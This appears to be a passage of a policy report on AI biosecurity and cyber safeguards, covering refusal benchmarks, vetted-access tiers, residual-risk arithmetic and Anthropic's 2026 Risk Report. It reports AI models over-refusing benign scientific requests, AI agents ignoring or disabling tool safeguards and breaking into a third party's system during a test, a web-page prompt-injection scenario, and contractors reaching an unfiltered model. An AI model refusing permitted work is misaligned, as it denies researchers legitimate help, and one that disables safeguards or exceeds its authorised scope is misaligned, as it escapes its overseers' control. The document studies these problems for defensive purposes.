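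*J* involves a value judgment because it gives equal weight to a percentage point of either error. Grok 4.20 missed 18.3% of the dual-use prompts, while Opus 4.6 missed none but refused many more benign ones. Opus 4.6 does better if a point of missed dual-use prompts counts more than about 1.7 times as much as a point of wrongly refused benign ones. Anyone who worries mainly about pandemics would probably set the weight far higher than 1.7.

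Opus 4.7 compares poorly with Opus 4.6 regardless of how refusals of dual-use prompts are weighted against refusals of benign ones. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on it there, and its refusals of benign prompts more than doubled. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression. However, they did not test jailbreaks, and the stricter settings may have made Opus 4.7 harder to trick, which *J* would not measure.

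These scores describe the models together with any filters the services apply. Of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals, 99.8% received the same label for the reason given, which suggests a filter with a few standard replies. Refusal rates also varied by task. On human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 83.6% of requests to design enzymes but only 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure. These differences matter to scientists who use agents, because one refusal can end a long project. If a safeguard had an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping each step, an agent would finish about 60% of its ten-step projects.

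#### What counts as a request to refuse

The two benchmarks classify some requests differently. One of the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench asks for a protein that binds to a toxin from *Staphylococcus* bacteria, which someone developing a treatment might well want. BioSecBench-Refusal classifies nearly the same request, about a cobra toxin, as routine. A model that refused all requests of this kind would improve its score on RefusalBench and lower it on BioSecBench-Refusal.

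Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly aim at harm and have no legitimate purpose. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only 1 of 75 attempts with these prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's *J* rises from 0.13 to 0.92 when it is calculated with these prompts instead of the dual-use ones, because the model refuses blatant requests but answers most of the ambiguous ones. The paper relies on the dual-use score, while the online results table, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, gives prominence to the score from the openly harmful prompts. A *J* score therefore means little unless the tester states which requests the model was supposed to refuse.

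Refusal rates also exclude partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro partially answered 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, omitting some substance or adding warnings. Such answers range from a full procedure with a disclaimer to a harmless change of subject. Weidener and colleagues have not yet examined whether these answers would be useful to an attacker.

A third benchmark found less over-refusal. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses 542 prompts chosen by experts and sorted into three levels of risk. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, most models answered nearly all the benign prompts, and the strictest answered 75%. The wrongly refused prompts were mostly those closest to dangerous material. A student with a general question is therefore much less likely to be refused than a specialist in protein design or virology, and estimates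 of over-refusal depend heavily on which of these users the test prompts represent.

### Grok 4.6 and its changing versions

LatchBio reported on September 1, 2026 that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. Its *J* was therefore at least 0.24, and could be as high as 0.59 if none of the unfinished routine tasks were refusals. Grok 4.6 was the only model to pass 50% on both measures. Since a coin toss would be expected to score 50% on each, this result is as much evidence that the test is hard, or that the other systems are weak, as that Grok performs well.

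LatchBio attributes the result to reasoning, because nearly all the refusals came from the model itself. In one task, Grok identified an anonymised file as part of a plan to help a pathogen evade the immune system. In another, it detected that a harmless cover story did not match the attached file. It also answered requests aimed at neutralising toxins but refused requests to redesign them.

LatchBio calls the result a significant improvement on versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested earlier. The model's behaviour had changed under the same name, and LatchBio's announcement doesn't include the earlier scores or explain the change. Anyone who combines xAI's August model card with LatchBio's September test may therefore be describing two different systems. A refusal rate should be reported with the test date and, where the developer provides one, an exact version number.

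LatchBio describes the combined score as a weighted sum of the two rates, while xAI describes it as a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, Grok 4.6 would score about 62% either way. But a model that refused everything would score 50% with the sum and zero with the harmonic mean, so the choice could change how the strictest models rank.

xAI describes LatchBio as independent, and announced the results on the day LatchBio published them. In their announcements, neither company mentions whether xAI paid for the work, gave LatchBio special access or saw the tasks in advance. LatchBio's earlier findings count somewhat against favouritism, since it had reported in July that xAI's service, like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, tended to refuse routine tasks more than red-team ones. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because LatchBio and its partners have published only two of the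 107 tasks. They restrict the others for security reasons, which is sensible but leaves readers to trust the testers.

#### What the tests leave out

By Youden's measure, nearly every configuration in BioSecBench-Refusal would score below zero, while 18 of the 19 models in RefusalBench score above zero. A likely reason is that RefusalBench names the toxin or pathogen in the prompt, while BioSecBench-Refusal conceals it in the data. Recognising an openly stated hazard and detecting a hidden one are different abilities, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

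Developers worry most about a novice who asks dozens of questions over weeks. Neither benchmark simulates this attacker, since both present one task at a time and don't include jailbreaks. The red-team tasks also assume an attacker who knows enough biology to disguise a sequence. Threat models for novel weapons include such an attacker, but a novice may not know which sequence to hide.

The benchmarks also don't measure what happens to real users after a refusal. A blocked scientist might reword the question, switch to another company's model, or give up. Rewording or switching takes a few minutes, while giving up may mean losing a project, but a refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

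### Rare attackers and many false alarms

Suppose a provider handles one million biology conversations, ten of which are malicious, and its filter has a false positive rate of 0.05%. The filter will wrongly flag about 500 harmless conversations. If it also catches all ten malicious ones, about 1 in 51 flagged conversations will be malicious.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and shows what it depends on:

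odds that a flag is real = (malicious ÷ harmless conversations) × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

= (10 ÷ 999,990) × (1 ÷ 0.0005) ≈ 1 to 50.

A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is malicious by 2,000, but the odds before the flag are about 1 in 100,000. For half of flagged conversations to be malicious, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%, 50 times lower than it is now. The true positive rate can't be improved, because it is already 100% in this example.

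False flags fall mostly on specialists, so even a low average rate can burden them heavily. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 500 conversations in a million, and virologists account for 20,000 of the conversations and 400 of the false flags. Their false positive rate is then 2%, 40 times the average, while everyone else's is about 0.01%. This helps explain how Anthropic could measure a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic for its newest classifiers while, in the same period, its models refused a third or more of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. The two figures concern different systems as well as different users, but an average over all traffic would hide the burden on specialists in any case.

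The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the provider does next. If the provider closed an account after a single flag, it would expel about 50 honest users for every attacker. Human reviewers could read all 510 flagged conversations in about 85 hours, at ten minutes each. A second automatic check might reduce that work. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept nine of the ten malicious conversations, reviewers would have 14 conversations left to read, nine of them malicious. This assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes, an assumption that is least likely to hold for research that closely resembles an attack.

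### Moving the check outside the conversation

A provider can also reduce false alarms by verifying who the user is, since the user's word isn't enough. When Weidener and colleagues added an instruction stating that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt in the sample. The refusals are reasonable, because an attacker could type the same sentence. With vetted access, the provider checks the claim separately and then loosens the safeguards for that account.

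Cybersecurity needs vetted access more than biology does, because the text of a request often doesn't show whether the user is an attacker or a defender. Breaking through a company's login page is legitimate if the company hired the person to test it, and a crime otherwise. OpenAI's rules on cyber abuse cover dual-use activities carried out with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. No list of topics can enforce such a rule. Blocking requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) stops defenders from confirming that a flaw is real, while allowing them lets attackers through. In biology, few people have a legitimate reason to make a virus spread more easily, so a filter on that topic interferes less with legitimate work.

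Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many cyber defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. That month OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for defenders it had vetted.

#### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three. The higher tiers cover penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

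| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer |
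| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual must show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can support an application for Red Team Access with evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a sample of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

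Even for approved users, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier. It also warns them that they may still meet refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. After vetting, the filter still has to distinguish between kinds of task, since a defender may confirm that a flaw exists but needs a higher tier to develop exploits. That boundary is difficult to draw, though a mistake matters less when the provider knows who is asking.

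#### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers with reduced refusals. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and reviewing code, and individuals can apply. Red also covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and only organisations can apply. Red also gives access to specialised cyber models, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval.

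The limits are tighter on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a small group of testers has access to the model's most advanced cyber features. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had chosen the right ones.

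OpenAI told Fortune that it would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in Astra's calibration. It has only partly done so. Under OpenAI's current rules, a Blue user gets reduced refusals on Astra only within an organisation that also has approval for Red. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, the user needs Red access. An independent researcher with Blue access can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but is still subject to the standard safeguards on both versions of Astra.

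Under these rules, access depends on both the user and the model, so the same person doing the same defensive work needs stronger credentials to use a more capable model. This is an advantage over a fixed topic list, because OpenAI can restrict access to a more dangerous new model without changing what counts as legitimate work. But it also keeps the most capable models from some defenders, who are likely to be independent researchers and small organisations.

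#### How vetted access can fail

Because approval loosens the safeguards, vetting has to be harder to fool than the filter it replaces. If a dishonest applicant had a 10% chance of approval and a 1% chance of getting past the ordinary filter, applying would be the better way to get access. Applicants leave a record of who they are, which should deter some dishonest ones. But a state agency or criminal group could set up a real company with real testers and easily describe plausible work.

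An attacker can also steal an approved account, so OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to sign in with a physical security key, and disables passwords and text-message codes. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. For Red Team Access, organisations must also have background checks and control over their devices and outgoing network traffic. They attest to these measures themselves, so a careless organisation might get approval with weaker security than it claims.

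Approved users may pass their access on, deliberately or by building it into a product. OpenAI forbids reselling Daybreak or offering it to customers. Anthropic lets security firms apply to use Claude for clients if the firm's staff run the model and review the results, and the client never prompts it or sees its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model directly.

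Monitoring is supposed to catch misuse that vetting misses. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. But misuse is hard to catch when it is rare. If only one in a million conversations from approved users were malicious, a filter with a 0.05% false positive rate would raise about 500 false alarms for each real one. A professional attacker's conversations may also look exactly like a professional defender's, since the provider usually can't verify that each target's owner gave permission.

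Stricter vetting also excludes more honest people. Volunteers maintain much of the software that companies rely on, and a rule that admitted only large firms would leave these volunteers with weaker tools than their attackers might have. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept individuals in their lowest tiers, but not in the tiers for offensive testing. Individuals need an acceptable identity document and a paid plan to enter either programme. Large organisations can qualify more easily because they already hold the certificates and audit reports that count as evidence.

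OpenAI warns that Daybreak does not remove all safeguards or refusals, even in the Red tier. When it first announced trusted access, it also kept its bans on stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. Some press accounts exaggerate what approval removes, including TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, which describes such programmes as giving vetted companies models "free of guardrails".

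Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place in every tier, so approval under a cyber programme does not lift them for a biologist. Vetting users also does not prevent a model from exceeding its instructions. An approved tester might ask an agent to carry out an authorised attack on one company's system, and the agent might break into another company's system on the way, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

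## Estimating how much risk the safeguards remove

A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests does not make an attack 90% less likely. Some of the people it stops would have failed anyway, others will get the same help elsewhere, and one person who gets past it may be more dangerous than all the rest. To estimate the residual risk, a developer has to consider what would-be attackers do before they encounter the safeguards and after the safeguards stop them.

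### From intention to attack

A safeguard prevents an attack only if several things are true of the same person. The person must intend serious harm, choose this model and fail to get past its safeguards. The model must have been able to give real uplift, and the person must find no equally good substitute. Finally, the missing help must make the difference between success and failure in the laboratory. As a formula,

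attacks prevented = *N* × *c* × *b* × (1 − *r*) × (*s*₁ − *s*₀).

Here *N* is the number of people who seriously try in a year, *c* is the share of them who choose this model, *b* is the share of these users that the safeguards stop, and *r* is the share of stopped users who find an equally good substitute. The chance of success in the laboratory is *s*₁ with the model's help and *s*₀ without.

Nobody knows the real numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that 40 people a year try to use the model for an attack, and that each has a 3% chance of success with its help and a 1% chance without it. With no safeguards, they would carry out an average of 1.2 successful attacks a year. Suppose safeguards keep 36 of them from getting the model's help. The four who still get it account for 0.12 attacks. Half of the other 36 find an equal substitute and account for 0.54, and the rest use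 only the internet and account for 0.18. The total is 0.84, so the safeguards prevent 30% of the attacks these 40 people would have carried out, although they block 90% of the people.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Attacks a year without safeguards | Attacks a year with safeguards | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 0.84 | 30% |
| Safeguards stop 99% of attackers | 1.20 | 0.80 | 33% |
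| Safeguards stop 50% of attackers | 1.20 | 1.00 | 17% |
| Nobody finds an equal substitute | 1.20 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 95% of those stopped find one | 1.20 | 1.16 | 3% |
| The model raises success only to 1.2% | 0.48 | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Both chances of success are ten times lower | 0.12 | 0.08 | 30% |

Improving the safeguards from 90% to 99% would take a great deal of work and prevent only another 3% of attacks. By contrast, the availability of substitutes can double the safeguards' benefit or nearly eliminate it. If the model gives little uplift, no safeguard can prevent much. If laboratory work is much harder than assumed, the safeguards prevent the same share of attacks but a far smaller number.

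Uplift also limits the share of attacks that safeguards can prevent. If a model multiplies the chance of success by *U*, safeguards can prevent at most 1 − 1/*U* of the successful attacks, because the rest would have succeeded without the model. Hong and colleagues estimated *U* at 1.42 for a novice on a typical laboratory task, which gives a limit of about 30%. But a weapon takes several tasks. If the same gain applied independently to each of five, *U* would be about 5.8 and the limit about 83%. A small disagreement about uplift on one task can therefore become a large disagreement about how many attacks safeguards could prevent.

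The example treats all attackers alike, which can make safeguards look better than they are. Suppose that 36 of the 40 are novices with a 0.5% chance of success and four are trained biologists with a 25% chance. If safeguards stop every novice but none of the biologists, they stop 90% of attackers but prevent at most about 15% of successful attacks.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) gives some evidence about who attempts misuse. It covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. In one case, WDBO reports, a user asked for help making a virus more harmful. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Attackers may have avoided those models or had no access to them, or Anthropic may have failed to catch the ones who used them. The company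 picked the most notable cases, so they don't show how many people attempt misuse.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what someone can carry out in a laboratory is still a significant constraint. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It identifies three technical barriers that make their success very unlikely at present, and proposes capability thresholds that would show when AI had begun to weaken those barriers. Such thresholds are useful because each corresponds to something an attacker must do.

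### Substitutes for a guarded model

Someone blocked by the safeguards can still use the internet, another company's model or an open-weight model. The internet is probably the least useful of these. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio describes a stark difference between getting all the information in one answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success. An open-weight model can give such answers, and its users can remove any safeguards it has.

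In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Four months is probably an underestimate. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models. Epoch's scores show how much the definition of catching up matters. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6. It beat GPT-5 (150.0), which was then more than eight months old, but not Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five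 months old.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were further behind on private tests than on public ones, possibly because models had seen the public questions in training. It also found that the gap had grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives UK AISI's figures for cyber capabilities.

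| Source | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, as reported in August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

No comparable estimate appears to exist for biology, although someone could calculate one from the biology scores SecureBio publishes, which cover models from nine companies over more than three years. But how far open-weight models lag behind the best model matters less than whether they have reached the level an attacker needs. If they have, filtering a more capable closed model prevents fewer attacks.

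The useful period can be short. About two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Alibaba released an open-weight Qwen model that scored slightly higher on Epoch's index (145.8 versus 143.4). The margins of error overlap, and the index does not measure biology specifically. Still, anyone who thought Opus 4 needed strong safeguards because of its general ability had reason to worry about the Qwen model too.

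### What a delay is worth

Even if open-weight models will catch up within a year, the delay from filtering a closed model has value, partly because it recurs with every generation of models. Suppose the yearly risk of an attack grows steadily as the models available to attackers improve. If safeguards on all the closed models keep attackers several months behind, the risk at any moment is lower than it would otherwise be. The growth rates in this table are invented.

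| Growth in risk | Attackers 4 months behind | Attackers 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 21% lower | 37% lower |
| Quadruples every year | 37% lower | 60% lower |

Delaying attackers' access by a given time is more useful when the risk is growing faster. But this calculation assumes that every closed developer has effective safeguards. A filter on one company's model protects only while that model is more capable than the best unguarded alternative, which may be another closed model released a few weeks later. The benefit also shrinks if the risk stops growing, for example because open-weight models can already give attackers everything they need.

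Defenders can use the delay to make permanent improvements. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic held back general release when tests showed a large jump in its models' hacking ability, and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Defenders must still fix each flaw after it is found, but those they fix in time stay fixed after attackers get an equally capable model.

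Biology has no such quick repair. A few extra months could help people develop vaccines, improve outbreak detection or pass laws, but these usually take longer than the lag. US senators introduced a bipartisan biosecurity bill in February 2026, which NTI considers the most significant recent policy development. By Epoch's estimate of the lag, open-weight models would have matched that month's best closed models by about June.

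### Screening DNA orders

Most people who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would have to order at least some of the DNA. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and investigates any matches. Screening happens after the attacker has a plan, so it works the same way whether the plan came from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

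In the invented example, 0.84 attacks a year remained after the model's safeguards. If DNA screening stopped half of them, it would prevent another 0.42, more than the 0.36 that the safeguards prevented. It would also halve attacks by the 60 people who never used the model. A developer may therefore reduce the total danger more by helping suppliers screen than by improving an already strong filter.

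Screening does nothing against someone who obtains a pathogen from nature or makes a chemical weapon, which adds to the gaps left by suppliers that skip it and by the disguised fragments in ABC-Bench. It has improved somewhat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites recent tests in which upgraded screening software caught some sequences that AI had rewritten or that someone had split into fragments, but adds that screening methods must keep adapting as design techniques improve. It also cites a June 2026 open letter supporting mandatory screening.

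The Frontier Model Forum gives another reason to strengthen later barriers such as DNA order screening. It says recent experiments suggest that safeguards built into individual biological design tools will not be enough, because AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. An agent running on the attacker's own computer cannot disable screening done by the supplier, though it may help the attacker disguise an order to get past it. A model that refuses to give this help therefore protects the screening, until attackers can get the same help from a model that does not refuse.

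### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Developers make their arguments about residual risk in safety cases, which usually cover one system and one use, and in broader documents such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover all the company's models.

A developer can argue that its model is unable to give dangerous help, that the model is able but safeguards prevent it, or that attackers already have something equally good. While the model is unable, the quality of the safeguards hardly matters, because someone who jailbreaks it gains nothing dangerous. Once the developer can no longer claim inability, its argument depends entirely on the safeguards. The developer must then show that its classifiers work, that they are running everywhere, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without them.

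Anthropic has reached this point for known weapons. It still claims that its models lack the relevant capability for novel ones, but that claim has become narrower. According to The Next Web, the August 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers, but concludes that they do not meet the revised CB-2 threshold, which requires that they replace scarce experts. In its *Review of the CB risk determination*, MCNAIR agreed that the later Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to cross that threshold, but thought the conclusion depended too heavily on the subjective judgments of a few experts.

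ASL-3 security does not cover theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes that no frontier developer can currently stop them. The company also expects theft to become more attractive as other ways of getting at a model close, so stricter filters and vetting may increase the incentive to steal the weights.

The argument that attackers already have something equally good is about marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what exists. If five developers released equally capable models without safeguards, each could correctly say that its own model added little, but the public would still face the danger of all five. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomes the coverage of both marginal and absolute risk in Anthropic's August report. Absolute risk is the total danger from a model, regardless of what else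 is available.

Some of the evidence in these arguments is indirect. Anthropic considered whether someone could hide instructions on a web page to hijack a customer's classifier-exempt agent and make it work on a weapon. It judged this extremely unlikely, partly because criminals already have a strong financial reason to hijack agents for free computing, and nobody seems to have done so on a large scale. That is reasonable evidence that mass hijacking is hard, but weaker evidence about a weapons maker, who might need only a few agents and would try to stay unnoticed.

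### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering events up to July 15. In it, the company rates the risk from both known and novel chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. The report has no separate chapter or rating for cyberattacks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on another part of the report, describes the chemical and biological part as less formalised. That makes it harder for readers to find the step they disagree with.

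#### The odds of a novel weapon

Anthropic estimates the risk from novel weapons by multiplying probabilities. According to thezvi, it gives each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and each such weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the separate figures gives both ends of that range if there are ten potential attackers.

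The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, so "low" covers very different situations. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. At 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, the expected damage would still be tens of billions.

thezvi thinks the probabilities of an attempt and of use are too low, and distrusts any argument that an event is unlikely because it requires several unlikely steps. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company itself cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical programmes. Those programmes may not be trying to make anything as dangerous as the weapons in Anthropic's estimate. If all ten potential attackers were trying, though, the top estimate would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 5 per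 decade. These figures also describe the danger as a whole, so they don't reveal how much of it Claude's safeguards remove.

#### Eleven months without classifiers

The report also disclosed a serious gap in the safeguards. Anthropic hires contractors through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, its biological classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms these contractors used. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic says many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors".

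The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of what the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic's reviewers had nothing to review. The gap had existed since Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, and it was still open in February 2026, when the first Risk Report rated the risk "very low". Anthropic now says that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" in that report, and has changed the February rating to "low".

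After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62 transcripts from other work and a random 30 from red-teaming. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

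This is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Harmful requests from such a person would have looked like part of the job. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a reviewer who read 30 of them would have had only about an 8% chance of finding it.

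Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use. But the figures work out to an average of about 2,660 exchanges per person. Someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations, so knowing what each person asked over the whole period would be more reassuring. thezvi adds that a single exchange might be enough for an attacker stuck on one particular problem.

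A few contractors also exploited a flaw in the platforms to get an API key, which for about two weeks gave access to Claude Mythos Preview with no classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic closed this route the day it learned of it and reports that nobody took model weights or customer data.

Jailbreak tests would not have found either gap, because they measure how well classifiers resist attack where they are running. Suppose only 0.1% of attackers can defeat a classifier but 2% can find a route without one. The unguarded route then lets through 20 times as many people, and improving the classifier further barely reduces the total. Developers should report what share of traffic their classifiers cover, and regularly send test requests through every route to a model, including those for staff and contractors. Anthropic believes its discovery means there is "an increased likelihood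 of other, similar issues unknown to us". It says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

Outside reviewers have had a limited role in these reports. In the February report, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, which does not concern weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report by the time the company published it.

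### The approaches compared

Topic filters, capability evaluations and threshold frameworks fail in different ways, and some of the failures are hard to see from outside.

| | Topic filters | Capability evaluations | Threshold frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it controls** | Which subjects a user can get help with, however capable the model is | Nothing directly, but the results inform decisions about safeguards and release | When a developer must add safeguards or stop |
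| **Best evidence for it** | In about 1,700 hours, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest classifiers | Hong and colleagues' randomised trial measured what 153 novices could do in a real laboratory | Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 before they had proof of danger |
| **Typical failure** | Disguised requests get through, specialists get blocked, or some traffic never reaches the filter | Models get top scores on quick tests, or refusals and weak prompting hide what they can do | The company cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, or rewrites the threshold |
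| **How the failure shows** | Testers report a jailbreak or researchers complain; if logging is off too, there may be no sign | New models all score near the maximum, or a better test of the same model gives a higher result | The company announces that it "cannot rule out" a capability, or changes a definition shortly before a decision |
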